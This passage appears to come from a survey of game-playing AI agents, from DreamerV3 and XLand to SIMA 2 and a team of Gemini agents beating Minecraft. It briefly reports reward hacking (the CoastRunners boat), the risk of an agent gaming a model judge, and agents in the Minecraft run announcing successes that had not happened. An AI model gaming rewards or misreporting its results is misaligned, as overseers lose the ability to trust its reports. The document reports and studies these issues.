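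In tests on 14 tasks, DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct its observations, and much less on learning to predict rewards. In DeepMind's 2016 experiments with A3C, by contrast, learning to reconstruct images lowered the final scores. This may be because A3C acted on real images, while DreamerV3's policy learns from the model's codes and cannot use anything they leave out.

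### One group of settings for 150 tasks

Researchers usually have to adjust a reinforcement-learning algorithm for each new kind of task, partly because rewards differ so much in size. Where PopArt tracked the average return on each level, DreamerV3 has its networks predict a compressed version of large numbers:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

The formula turns 1 into 0.69, 1,000 into 6.9 and −1,000 into −6.9. Reversing it recovers the original number, so the agent can still tell a small reward from a large one.

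The agent also receives a small fixed bonus for varying its actions, which would have no effect next to returns in the hundreds. DreamerV3 therefore divides returns by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, but only when that gap is larger than 1. If most returns lie between 0 and 500, it divides them by 500. If an agent has found almost no reward and its returns lie between 0 and 0.1, DreamerV3 does not rescale them. Dividing by 0.1 would magnify differences that are mostly noise, and the agent might stop exploring.

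A further adjustment keeps the world model from making its codes predictable in the easiest way, which is to leave all the information out of them. Training puts ten times as much weight on improving the predictions as on making the codes easier to predict, and it stops optimizing either once the mismatch between predictions and codes falls below about 1.44 bits.

Hafner and colleagues kept these settings fixed and trained agents on more than 150 tasks, using a single graphics processor for each agent. DreamerV3 did better on the thirty levels of DMLab-30 after 100 million steps than IMPALA had after a billion. In Frostbite, where DQN had done badly, DreamerV3 scored 41,888 after the same 200 million frames, almost ten times the score of DeepMind's games tester. But it still scored below the human reference in Montezuma's Revenge and Skiing, two of the games Agent57 had been designed to handle.

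### DreamerV3 in Minecraft

Hafner and colleagues trained ten agents for 100 million steps each without tuning the algorithm for Minecraft, and all ten found at least one diamond. IMPALA and Rainbow, which the researchers tuned for the game, found none. PPO, which used the same settings for every task, also found none.

However, finding one diamond during training is a low bar. At the end of training, DreamerV3 obtained a diamond in 0.4% of episodes. It collected an average of about nine of the 12 items on the route, compared with seven for IMPALA, the next best agent. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) suggests that DreamerV3's recurrent network may not remember enough for such a long task.

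Each agent trained for nine days, with 64 copies of the game running at once. Scientific American (2025) instead reported that the agent needs about nine days of continuous play to find a diamond. At normal speed, the 100 million steps each agent trained on would take about 58 days of play. That is over 12 times the limit in MineRL's research track but a twenty-fifth of what WinOrGoHome used in 2021.

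Hafner and colleagues also made the game easier in several ways:

- Blocks broke faster, so the agent did not have to hold a button down for hundreds of steps.
- The agent crafted an item with a single action instead of using the menus.
- Besides a small image, it received its health, exact counts of the items in its inventory and a record of which items it had already obtained.
- Each of the 12 items on the route earned one point, the first time the agent obtained it.

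The paper describes DreamerV3 as the first algorithm to collect diamonds "from scratch without human data or curricula". This is a narrower claim than being the first to find diamonds by reinforcement learning, which WinOrGoHome's agent did in 2021 with hand-picked actions and more detailed rewards. DreamerV3 had much less help of that kind and found far fewer diamonds.

### Dreamer 4

DreamerV3 still had to make its early mistakes in the real game, which would be dangerous for a robot. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) avoided this in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* by training Dreamer 4 entirely on 2,541 hours of recordings that OpenAI had collected from contractors and released. Dreamer 4 played the game only when it was tested.

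An agent that cannot practise in the game needs a much better world model, because nothing will correct the model's mistakes. Dreamer 4 has two billion parameters, ten times as many as DreamerV3 used in Minecraft. One network compresses each video frame. Another, a transformer, predicts the next compressed frame from the previous 9.6 seconds of frames and actions. It turns random noise into a frame in four passes, while a typical model of this kind needs 64 or more. Using fewer passes lets it run at 21 frames a second on one graphics processor, slightly faster than Minecraft.

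Training had three phases:

1. The world model learned to predict the recorded video.
2. The researchers gave the network extra outputs for actions and rewards. It learned to copy the players on 20 subtasks, such as mining iron ore or placing a furnace, and to recognise when a subtask had succeeded.
3. The policy practised inside the world model's predictions, starting from recorded moments and using the predicted rewards. A penalty kept it close to the imitation policy, as in OpenAI's method.

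To check Dreamer 4's world model, a person tried to complete 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside its predictions. The person completed 14, compared with five in Oasis, the best rival model. Oasis often added large structures that the player had not built. In Dreamer 4's model, inventory items were sometimes unclear or changed into something else.

Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long episodes of the real game. They compared it with OpenAI's policy before reinforcement learning and with an imitation agent based on Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on text and images.

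| Item | OpenAI's policy, imitation only | Gemma 3 agent | Dreamer 4 before imagined practice | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3% | 98.5% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Stone pickaxe | 0% | 76.7% | 89.4% | 90.1% |
| Iron ingot | 0.1% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 39.5% |
| Iron pickaxe | 0% | 11.2% | 16.9% | 29.0% |
| Diamond | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |

Practice inside the world model made a large difference to the later items but little to the early ones. The diamond rate is imprecise because it is based on only seven successful episodes. The number of episodes in which the agent obtained an iron pickaxe rose from 169 to 290, which is much stronger evidence that it learned something useful from predicted video.

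During the test, the researchers also guided Dreamer 4 with a fixed list of 25 instructions, which began with mining ten logs, crafting twenty planks, and making and placing a crafting table, and ended with the diamond. The agent had learned how to carry out each step, but it didn't have to plan the sequence itself. Before imagined practice, it made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of episodes, while a version without the subtask instructions made one in only 0.1%.

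The paper reports that Dreamer 4 did better than OpenAI's agent with 100 times less data. That figure counts all 270,000 hours of video OpenAI found, but OpenAI trained its policy on the 70,000 hours left after filtering, so the true ratio is closer to 30. The comparison also leaves out OpenAI's final agent, which had practised in the game and found diamonds far more often than Dreamer 4.

Another experiment suggests that future world models could learn mostly from ordinary video. Hafner and colleagues trained the model on all the recordings but gave it the players' actions for only 100 hours. On two measures of image accuracy, it achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement that came from having all the actions. When they supplied actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, the model also predicted the effects of actions fairly well in the Nether and the End, two very different-looking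 regions it had seen only in video without actions. However, the agent that found diamonds had trained with the actions for every hour of the recordings.

### Comparing the three agents

| | Video PreTraining | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human data** | About 70,000 hours of online video and 1,962 hours of recorded play | None | 2,541 hours of recorded play |
| **Practice in the game** | Over 20 years | About 58 days | None |
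| **Interface** | Image, keyboard and mouse | Image, inventory and health; ready-made crafting actions | Image, keyboard and mouse |
| **Simplifications** | Rewards for items on the route | Rewards for items on the route; faster block breaking | List of 25 instructions |
| **Length of episode** | 10 minutes | Up to 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| **Diamond rate** | Almost 20% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

OpenAI's agent was the best player, since it found diamonds most often, in the shortest episodes and with the controls that people use. But the other two agents' low rates do not mean that their methods were worse, because OpenAI's agent needed both the video and the practice. Dreamer 4's 0.7% is also not directly comparable with DreamerV3's 0.4%, because Dreamer 4 had twice as much time per episode, harder controls and a written plan.

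Each agent received rewards or instructions for the steps that lead to a diamond, such as making a wooden pickaxe and a furnace, so none had to work out those steps for itself. People usually learn the steps from others too, but they can read them once in a guide and follow them.

DreamerV3 is the best evidence of a general method, in the sense Hassabis gave the word in 2016. With fixed settings, the same algorithm learned to play Atari games and Minecraft, navigate 3D mazes and control simulated robots. Keyon Vafa, a computer scientist at Harvard who commented on the work for Scientific American, called this "a notoriously hard problem" and the results "fantastic". But Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that DreamerV3 learns separate models and policies for those tasks, so its results do not show that a trained policy can transfer to another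 game.

There is less evidence that the other two methods are general. Baker and colleagues argue that their method would work wherever people have posted enough video, such as recordings of computer use, but they tested it only in Minecraft. Hafner and colleagues also trained Dreamer 4's world model on recordings of a robot arm, and people could make the arm in the model's predictions pick up objects. They did not train an agent to control the arm.

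All three agents were specialists. OpenAI tried to make its imitation policy follow requests by training it on what players said in their videos, but the policy responded only weakly. Dreamer 4 could switch between 20 subtasks with one network, a step towards an agent that does what it is asked, but every subtask was part of the route to a diamond.

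## Agents trained across many worlds, 2021 to 2026

While OpenAI and Google DeepMind trained specialist agents for Minecraft, other DeepMind researchers trained one agent on as many different tasks as possible. By 2018, one network had learned the thirty levels of DMLab-30, but people had designed every level. In the next project, a program designed the tasks.

### XLand

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) introduced XLand, a 3D environment in which a generator produces both the worlds and the games. Each world has floors at different heights, joined by ramps, and contains cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. Even a small grid of 9 by 9 tiles allows more than 10^16 layouts. Players move and see much as in DeepMind Lab, and each carries a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three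 seconds.

Each player in a game has a goal made of simple conditions, such as holding, being near or seeing an object, or the opposites of these. In hide and seek, one player has to see the opponent and the other has to stay unseen. A goal can include alternatives, such as "put the black pyramid near the yellow sphere, or put it on the orange floor". The player earns one point for each step in which at least one alternative is fully satisfied, up to 900 points in a two-minute episode. Stooke and colleagues calculated that about 200 basic conditions allow more than 10^37 two-player games.

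The agent receives the image on its screen and its own goal, but not the other players' goals. It does not receive its score either, so it has to judge from the image whether it has succeeded.

Most of these tasks would teach a given agent nothing, because they are too easy or too hard for it. Before training on a task, the system therefore ran ten episodes with the agent and ten with a player that acted at random. It kept the task only if it passed three tests:

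1. The agent rarely got a high score.
2. The agent usually did better than random play.
3. Random play did badly.

Suppose a high score means more than 450 points, and the agent has to beat random play by more than 2 points every time. A task passes if the agent scores between 3 and 20 and random play scores 0. If the agent scores 0 every time, the task is too hard for now but may pass later. Population-based training, the method from Capture the Flag, adjusted the thresholds as the agents improved. Over time, the selected games became more competitive and the opponents became stronger, although nobody had programmed either change.

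Early agents also seldom reached any goal, so they earned reward for reaching a goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again, which encouraged them to keep changing things. The agents came in five generations, and each generation after the first started by imitating the best agent of the previous one.

### Measuring progress without a single score

An average score across XLand games would mean little, because some games allow far more points than others and nobody knows the best possible score for most of them. Stooke and colleagues divided the agent's score on each game by an estimate of the best obtainable score, based on other agents they had trained. They then sorted the results from worst to best and recorded the score at every percentile from 0 to 50. They counted one agent as better than another only if it scored at least as high at each of these percentiles and higher at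 one or more.

For example, suppose agent A scores 100% on two games out of five and 0% on the other three, while agent B scores 40% on all five. Both average 40%, but B is better because it scores 40% at every percentile up to the median, while A scores 0%. The measure stops at the median so that high scores on a minority of games cannot make up for failure on the rest. Sometimes neither agent is better, such as when one has the higher median but fails completely on more games.

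On test tasks kept out of training, the final agent scored 82% at the 10th percentile and 112% at the median. Scores could exceed 100% because the estimates they were measured against came from weaker agents. In another experiment, training without task selection lowered the score at the 10th percentile by about 65%.

The agent earned some reward on 95% of the test tasks. Stooke and colleagues found that the rest were impossible even for a person, so they stated that the agent scored in every task people could solve. That is an easy standard to meet, since a single point out of 900 is enough. The percentile scores are more demanding, but they compare the agent with other DeepMind agents, not with people.

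### Hide and seek and other held-out games

The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and Capture the Flag, and kept them out of training. As the hider, the final agent ran up a ramp and stayed on the far side of a platform from its opponent. As the seeker, it followed its opponent closely, whereas an earlier agent stood still once it had the opponent in view. In Capture the Flag, it usually returned to its base with the other side's cube. Across the 42 tasks, it averaged 585 points, at least 65% of the best possible score.

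These games combined familiar parts in new ways. The agent had trained on games in which it had to see another player, but never against an opponent whose goal was to hide. The games were still a harder test than the new maps in DeepMind's Quake III experiment, because the goal changed too.

In one task, the agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor in a world without ramps, a kind of world the generator never produced. It threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had been looking for a ramp or moving objects around because it did not know what to do. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with coloured spheres, the agent never deliberately picked the sphere that would beat its opponent's.

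When the agent could not do a task at first, training it on that task for a further 100 million steps often improved its performance greatly. This training took about 30 minutes of computing and was equivalent to about five months of continuous play.

### AdA

DeepMind's next XLand agent could improve within minutes of play. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by the Adaptive Agent Team, presented AdA, which trained in a new version of XLand whose rules it might have to discover. For example, a black cube and a yellow sphere might turn into a purple pyramid when they touch.

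Each AdA episode consists of several trials of the same task. After each trial, the world returns to its starting state, but the agent keeps its memory of what it saw, what it did and what rewards it received. Its network doesn't change during the episode, so it improves only by using this memory. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, bases each action on what the agent remembers. Training rewards the agent for its performance across all the trials, so exploring for part of the first trial can increase its total reward.

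If the goal is to hold a purple pyramid and the world contains four other objects but no pyramid, the agent has six pairs to try. An agent that finds the right pair on its fifth attempt may run out of time in the first trial. In the second trial it can bring those two objects together immediately, while an agent without memory would have to search again.

The team compared AdA with people on hand-made tasks that neither had seen before. Both improved over the first few trials, and the team concluded that AdA adapted about as quickly as people did. This partly answers the objection that Lake and colleagues had raised using the game Frostbite, where DQN needed hundreds of hours to learn what people learned in minutes.

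But AdA had first practised for billions of steps on other tasks with the same kinds of objects and rules, while the human players had a lifetime of experience with other things. Under François Chollet's measure, that practice would count as experience. AdA also lost what it learned in an episode when the episode ended, because its network did not change. The result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce an agent that learns quickly within a family of tasks that a generator can supply in vast numbers.

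### Gato

XLand's tasks all shared one body and one set of controls. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) went further in *A Generalist Agent*, training a single network, Gato, to play games, control simulated and real robots, caption images and hold simple conversations.

Gato converts words, patches of images, button presses and the positions of a robot's joints into sequences of tokens, like the numbered pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. It then predicts the next tokens. If they stand for an action, software turns them back into a button press or a movement. A short recording of the task, placed at the start of the sequence, shows Gato which task to do.

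Gato learned by imitation, without rewards. For the simulated tasks, DeepMind first trained specialist agents by reinforcement learning, then trained Gato on records of their play. DeepMind Lab supplied 254 of the tasks, more than any other source, but only 9% of the training data.

Gato reached at least half of the specialist's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks, on a scale where random play is 0%. It matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games. A version of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44, so training on a wider range of tasks lowered Gato's performance on Atari.

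Luo and colleagues warn that sharing a network between tasks does not by itself demonstrate transfer. Reed and colleagues tested transfer by keeping four tasks out of training. They hoped that Gato could learn a new task from recordings placed at the start of its input, but it could not hold enough of them in memory. So they further trained a smaller version on recordings of each new task and varied its earlier training.

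| New task | Most useful earlier training | Effect of earlier training on text and images alone |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | All the data | None |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | All the data, by a small margin | Harmful |
| Collecting apples in DeepMind Lab | Other DeepMind Lab levels; more data added nothing | Helpful |
| Boxing on the Atari | None; starting from scratch worked best | No benefit |

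Earlier training helped with the DeepMind Lab task because the other levels were so similar. Training on dozens of other Atari games did not help with Boxing, perhaps because it looks so different from them. After 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one with a real robot arm, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network without earlier training. But Gato had already learned to stack red blocks on blue ones with the same arm. These results are evidence of transfer between closely related tasks, but they give little reason to think that learning to write captions made Gato better at games.

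### SIMA and SIMA 2

In March 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced it was shifting its focus from individual games to an agent that follows instructions in many games, and stressed that high scores were not the aim. The agent, SIMA, plays commercial games as a person does, by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. OpenAI's Universe had offered agents the same interface in 2016, but those agents learned mainly from scores, while SIMA used recordings of people playing to learn to follow instructions in ordinary language.

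The first SIMA could carry out about 600 basic instructions, such as "climb the ladder". In the 2024 experiments, an agent trained on nine games outperformed specialists trained on one game each. Agents trained on all but one of the games did nearly as well in the omitted game, on average, as the specialist trained on it. This is stronger evidence of transfer between games than Gato had provided. SIMA's absolute performance was modest. On selected tasks in the space game No Man's Sky, it succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 60% for people.

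*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) replaced most of the agent with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's general-purpose model. Most of the new training data came from people, some of whom played in pairs, with one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. A larger Gemini model added written reasoning and dialogue to some recordings. The agent then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks whose results software could check.

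SIMA 2 can use Gemini's existing knowledge. When asked to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it identifies the red one. It also follows instructions in French or Chinese, although its gameplay training was in English.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that SIMA 2 completed 65% of tasks in the games it had trained on, compared with 31% for SIMA 1 and 71% for people. SIMA 1 was given harder tests than in 2024, so this score can't be compared with its earlier one. People failed some tasks because of time limits as short as three seconds, and did better without limits. The small gap between SIMA 2 and people therefore reflects performance on short, timed tasks more than the ability to play a whole game. SIMA 2 was weakest at combat, which needs quick and precise control.

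Knowledge from text and images was far from enough for the automatically scored tasks. Without gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%. This gives some support to DeepMind's 2016 argument that agents need rich surroundings to act in, at least for learning to control a body. Learning to act also weakened other skills. By the end of training, SIMA 2 scored 8% lower than the original model on a coding test, 15% lower on a mathematics test and 20% lower on a science test. SIMA Team called these losses minor, but the last two seem too large for that description.

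According to *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, an associate professor at NYU, called SIMA 2 an interesting result because earlier attempts to train systems on multiple games had not succeeded. He described playing in real time from the screen alone as "hard mode".

### Games that SIMA 2 had never played

The SIMA Team completely held out ASKA, a Viking survival game released in June 2024, and Minecraft, where it tested the agents on 50 tasks such as collecting coal and fighting zombies. SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's in both games. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 kinds of task at least once, while SIMA 1 completed only two, collecting dirt and fighting a spider.

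People who had never played these games succeeded on about 32% of a sample of tasks in ASKA and 19% in Minecraft on their first attempts. SIMA Team suggested that SIMA 2 was approaching this level, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison. People typically failed because they ran out of time, while the agent failed because it explored badly. People also learned so fast that they no longer counted as beginners after two or three tasks.

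Minecraft was only partly new to SIMA 2, because Gemini had learned about it from text and images. ASKA is a better test in this respect, but it still shares tool use, building and gathering with the training games. People gave the agent instructions through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a story-driven game with an unfamiliar suction tool. The agent worked out from on-screen text that it had to hold down a mouse button to use the tool.

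### Practice that the agent sets itself

SIMA 2 could also learn a new game without further human recordings. The process uses three copies or versions of Gemini in different roles:

1. A task setter looks at the game and proposes something the agent can probably achieve.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. A judge watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counts as success.
4. SIMA 2 trains on its scored attempts, and the task setter concentrates on its weaker skills.

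The team first tested this in ASKA with a fixed list of tasks. SIMA 2 at first succeeded on fewer than a quarter of them and eventually succeeded on all, with a higher average score than people who had played for several hours. But the same kind of judge scored both the practice and the final result. If it mistakenly gave high marks for some behaviour, the agent could have learned that behaviour and appeared to improve. The team had reduced this risk by adjusting the judge's instructions to match human preferences.

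A second experiment is more convincing because it had an outside check. After practising on tasks that Gemini set, the agent got much further than the original SIMA 2, building a shelter within an hour under human instruction. It had learned to use ASKA's crafting menu, which it couldn't do at first. The researchers had told Gemini to concentrate on skills that matter for progress in the game, so people still chose the general direction.

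### Genie

Commercial games are limited in number, and each needs a licence. Google DeepMind's Genie models can instead generate a new playable world from a description or picture. The first *Genie* (Bruce and colleagues, 2024) learned from about 30,000 hours of video of two-dimensional platform games, without any record of which buttons the players pressed.

One part of the model compared successive frames and labelled the change between them with one of only eight codes. Another part predicted the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. Because the earlier frames already showed the scenery, the codes came to represent mostly changes that could not be predicted from those frames, such as the character moving left or jumping. A person could then choose a code and have the model draw the result. OpenAI's method for labelling Minecraft videos also inferred actions, but it needed recordings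 of real key presses for training.

Genie 2 extended this to three-dimensional worlds in December 2024. Genie 3, released in August 2025, generates them at 24 frames a second. It stores no map of the world and draws each frame from the description, the earlier frames and the player's latest input. If a player turns away from a house and then back, the model has to redraw the house using the earlier frames. At release, this worked for about a minute, and a session could last a few minutes.

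The SIMA Team tested SIMA 2 in realistic-looking cities and landscapes generated by Genie 3, although it had trained only in games and research environments. It could navigate to objects people named, but the team reported only examples, not a success rate. In a further experiment, SIMA 2 practised tasks in generated cities, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores there often rose by 25 points or more, and it improved on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes, such as walking to a red mushroom.

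This is evidence of transfer between places that look very different, but mainly for one skill, finding things. Gemini again judged the results, and in a generated world its judgments can be checked only against the images, because there is no underlying game.

Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) called the agent a significant step towards AGI but acknowledged that it had a short memory and struggled with long tasks. In 2011 Shane Legg, one of the team, had described a milestone in which a machine learns many games from raw perception and carries understanding from one to another. SIMA 2 comes close to this, but much of its understanding came from Gemini and recordings of people playing rather than from its own learning in the games.

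In early November 2026, Google DeepMind still featured SIMA 2 on its home page, with no successor, but it had a newer world model. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced that version in October, with sound, more advanced physics and natural human motion. *EVE Online Puts the Hardest Part of “Living Games” to the Test* (Scarr, 2026) reports that the company was also using a long-running online space game to study lasting memory and long-term planning. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* describes the company's Gemini agents, which took a different approach and finished Minecraft by writing programs to play it.

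### "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (2021) set out the theoretical case for training agents in rich worlds. In it, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and fellow reinforcement-learning researchers Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward.

They argued that a simple goal can require many abilities. A squirrel that wants to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them, plan for winter and mislead other squirrels. It doesn't need a separate goal for each ability. Similarly, an agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might eventually have to understand tides, use vehicles and persuade people to help. In a rich enough environment, they argued, maximising one reward could produce general intelligence. They also conjectured that a good enough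 reinforcement-learning agent could achieve this in practice, but offered no guarantee about how much experience it would need.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022) that a single number represents conflicting aims poorly. Suppose a cleaning robot's reward combines speed and safety. Someone has to set the balance in advance, and if the owner later wants more caution, the robot may have to learn again. An agent that kept separate scores could change its priorities immediately. They also worried that an agent maximising one number could sacrifice whatever that number left out, as when OpenAI's boat in CoastRunners sacrificed finishing the race.

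There are also tasks that some kinds of reward cannot express. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Precup and Singh themselves joined Abel, Dabney and colleagues to study rewards that depend only on the agent's current situation and action. Such rewards cannot express the rule that an agent on a grid should always walk in the same direction, whichever one it picks. If always going north and always going east both earn the maximum, then both moves must be equally good at every square, so an agent that switches between them also earns the maximum, although it breaks the rule. The problem disappears if the reward can also depend on the previous move, so this result limits how designers can write rewards more than it refutes the original proposal.

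A harder problem is that the proposal sets no limit on time or experience, so no failed experiment can disprove it. Results can only make it look more or less practical. AdA is the best evidence in its favour, because reward alone taught it to explore and test possibilities in unfamiliar tasks. In XLand, however, ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed range of tasks was not enough, and the researchers had to control which tasks the agents were given and, at first, what earned reward. SIMA 2 learned most of its abilities by imitating text and human play before it practised for reward.

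## General-purpose language models play the games, 2023 to 2026

Google DeepMind built SIMA 2 on a language model but still trained it on recordings of people playing. Other researchers skipped that training and connected a general-purpose model to a game, letting it play using what it had already learned from text, images and code.

To play a game, a language model needs a harness, which is software that turns the game into something the model can read, turns the model's replies into actions, and stores notes. The model's network does not change during play, and a long game soon exceeds the amount of text the model can read at once, so the notes have to contain anything it will need later.

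### MineDojo and Voyager

In 2022, Linxi Fan and colleagues released MineDojo, which combined over 3,000 Minecraft tasks with about 730,000 videos, 7,000 wiki pages and other online material about the game. A network called MineCLIP learned from the videos and their spoken commentary to measure how well a short clip matches a sentence. The researchers used this measure as a reward, so an agent could practise shearing a sheep without anyone programming a reward for it. The agents still learned by trial and error and mastered only short tasks.

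Voyager (2023), by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, used no reinforcement learning at all. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model, played by writing programs:

1. GPT-4 read a description of the player's situation and proposed a task, such as making a wooden pickaxe.
2. The harness looked through a library of earlier programs for any that might help.
3. GPT-4 wrote a new program in JavaScript. Mineflayer, an open-source library for controlling Minecraft characters, carried it out.
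4. GPT-4 received any error messages and corrected the program.
5. A separate request to GPT-4 asked whether the task had succeeded. If so, the program joined the library.

*VoyagerVision* (2025), a project based on Voyager, includes a prompt of this kind. The prompt lists the last program and its errors, nearby blocks and creatures, and the player's health, hunger, position and inventory. It also instructs the model to collect blocks with a ready-made function, "mineBlock", instead of Mineflayer's basic digging command. People had therefore already written code for some of the fiddly parts of the game.

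Within 160 rounds, Voyager obtained 63 different items, over three times as many as earlier language-model agents. It reached diamond tools in one run out of three. In tests by Wang and colleagues, both the model and the harness made a large difference. Voyager found 73% fewer items without the success check and 93% fewer with tasks in random order. It found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the programs as when the weaker GPT-3.5 did.

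### Pokémon

In February 2025 the AI company Anthropic began a public livestream of its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red, a 1996 Game Boy game. The player explores towns and caves, trains creatures to fight, and has to beat eight gym leaders before the final battles. Little happens until the player presses a button, so a model can take time to think at almost no disadvantage. Claude received screenshots and some data from the game's memory, pressed buttons and kept notes. An earlier Claude model had failed to leave the house where the game starts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat three gym leaders but spent days in a single cave.

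Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, which is nearly identical to Pokémon Red, in May 2025. It used a harness built by Joel Zhang, an independent engineer, who kept changing it during the 813-hour run. A second run, during which the harness was not changed, took about 406 hours.

The harness gave Gemini a lot of help. According to Google's technical report on Gemini, the model had trouble using the Game Boy's raw pixels, so the harness read the game's memory and supplied a map as text. Gemini could also call on separate copies of itself, with special instructions, to plan long routes and solve boulder-pushing puzzles.

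Knowledge from training text sometimes misled Gemini. In the 2004 remakes of the game, the player has to bring tea to thirsty guards. The original has no tea, but Gemini spent many hours looking for it.

OpenAI's models finished Pokémon Red the same year. The software connecting the model to the game changed little, but GPT-5 needed 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for the earlier o3.

### Four agents and the Ender Dragon

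Minecraft has no required ending, but most players regard killing the Ender Dragon as winning. Jeff Clune, who had worked on OpenAI's video-trained Minecraft agent, described the dragon to Scientific American in 2025 as an even bigger target than the diamond. To reach the dragon, a player has to collect blaze powder and ender pearls, usually from a dangerous region called the Nether, and craft them into Eyes of Ender. The eyes lead to an underground stronghold and open its portal to the End, where ten crystals on tall pillars keep healing the dragon.

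*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four copies of a Google DeepMind model beat the game in 27 hours and 14 minutes. They started in a randomly generated world on Easy difficulty, with cheat commands off and no human input.

As in Voyager, the agents acted by writing JavaScript programs for Mineflayer and read the results as text. But Faldor and colleagues gave them no task list, no ready-made skills and no strategy. One paragraph of instructions about the game set the goal and left the players to decide how to share the work. The agents also had more general instructions to check the results of their actions, build reusable tools, keep notes in a shared memory and report honestly. A fifth agent, which did not play, watched for cheating.

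| Time since the first program | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | A player called janesick proposes roles, and auratian replies with a different plan |
| 1 hour 42 minutes | The team opens a portal to the Nether |
| About 5½ hours | The team has 15 ender pearls in a shared chest |
| 10 hours 46 minutes | janesick calculates where the stronghold is |
| 13 hours 17 minutes | The portal to the End is open |
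| About 21 hours | auratian points out that the crystals are healing the dragon |
| 27 hours 14 minutes | bulicame kills the dragon |

The players soon settled into different jobs. One, gyldenia, gathered food, beds and flint, while bulicame dug for diamonds, janesick smelted iron and made tools, and auratian prepared the portal. Endermen, the creatures that drop ender pearls, are nearly three blocks tall and teleport towards a player who looks at them. Three of the players took advantage of this by building shelters with ceilings two blocks high, looking out, and killing the Endermen that came but could not get in.

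To find the stronghold, janesick used geometry. An Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold, so two throws from different places give two lines that cross near it. One throw started at 17.5 blocks east and −164.5 blocks south, in the game's coordinates, and flew in the direction (0.3237, −0.9461). The other line crossed this one about 1,280 blocks away:

east = 17.5 + 1,280 × 0.3237 ≈ 432

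south = −164.5 − 1,280 × 0.9461 ≈ −1,376

The portal room was at 463 and −1,406, so the estimate was off by 31 blocks in one direction and 30 in the other, or 43 in a straight line.

The players spent half the run on the fight in the End, where the dragon killed them 69 times. They read the dragon's internal state through Mineflayer and wrote down rules, such as approaching it only while it was perched. When the dragon got stuck at one point, all four players jumped into the void to return to their beds, which emptied the End and reset the dragon. The crystals were the main obstacle, and auratian worked out that a player could stack dirt to climb beside each pillar, punch the crystal and dig back down. Destroying all ten took four hours and 40 minutes, and the dragon died 39 minutes later.

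The team wrote 2,783 programs, 22% of which ended in an error. The players died 605 times, or about once every 11 minutes each, and monsters caused most of the deaths. Each player had a program running only about 40% of the time, and the game continued while the model was processing input and reasoning. These gaps probably contributed to the deaths, although Faldor and colleagues don't measure how much.

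Dying was also only a minor setback. A dead Minecraft player reappears at their bed, and teammates can often recover what the player was carrying. When auratian drowned with all twelve Eyes of Ender, the others told bulicame exactly where the eyes were and when they would disappear, and bulicame collected them with two and a half minutes left.

The agents' reports needed checking too. One of auratian's programs announced a success that had not happened, and auratian corrected the announcement two minutes later. One second after burning to death, janesick reported returning with twelve blaze powder, and gyldenia pointed out the contradiction.

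The four players' use of the model up to the win cost about $520 at list prices with an introductory discount, or $1,040 without it.

Faldor and colleagues describe several limits of the result. Mineflayer gives the exact position of nearby blocks, even behind solid rock, and an add-on plans routes around obstacles, whereas a person has to find ore and judge distances by eye. The run used the Easy difficulty setting, on which monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player. Gemini had also learned a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer in training, so the run did not test whether it could learn an unknown game. The agents also had web search. Faldor and colleagues found no sign of web use in the players' programs, their chat or the observing agent's report, but that evidence is indirect. They report one run, the first they tried, which doesn't show how often the same team would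 succeed.

Language models had killed the dragon before. Faldor and colleagues cite two earlier projects from outside the company. In one, a single Claude Opus 5 agent won on Normal difficulty in September 2026 with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools. The other used a known, favourable world on Peaceful difficulty. The run by the team of Gemini agents was new because its makers had added so little specifically for Minecraft. The Claude run shows that killing the dragon required neither Gemini nor a team of agents.

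### Minecraft with ordinary controls

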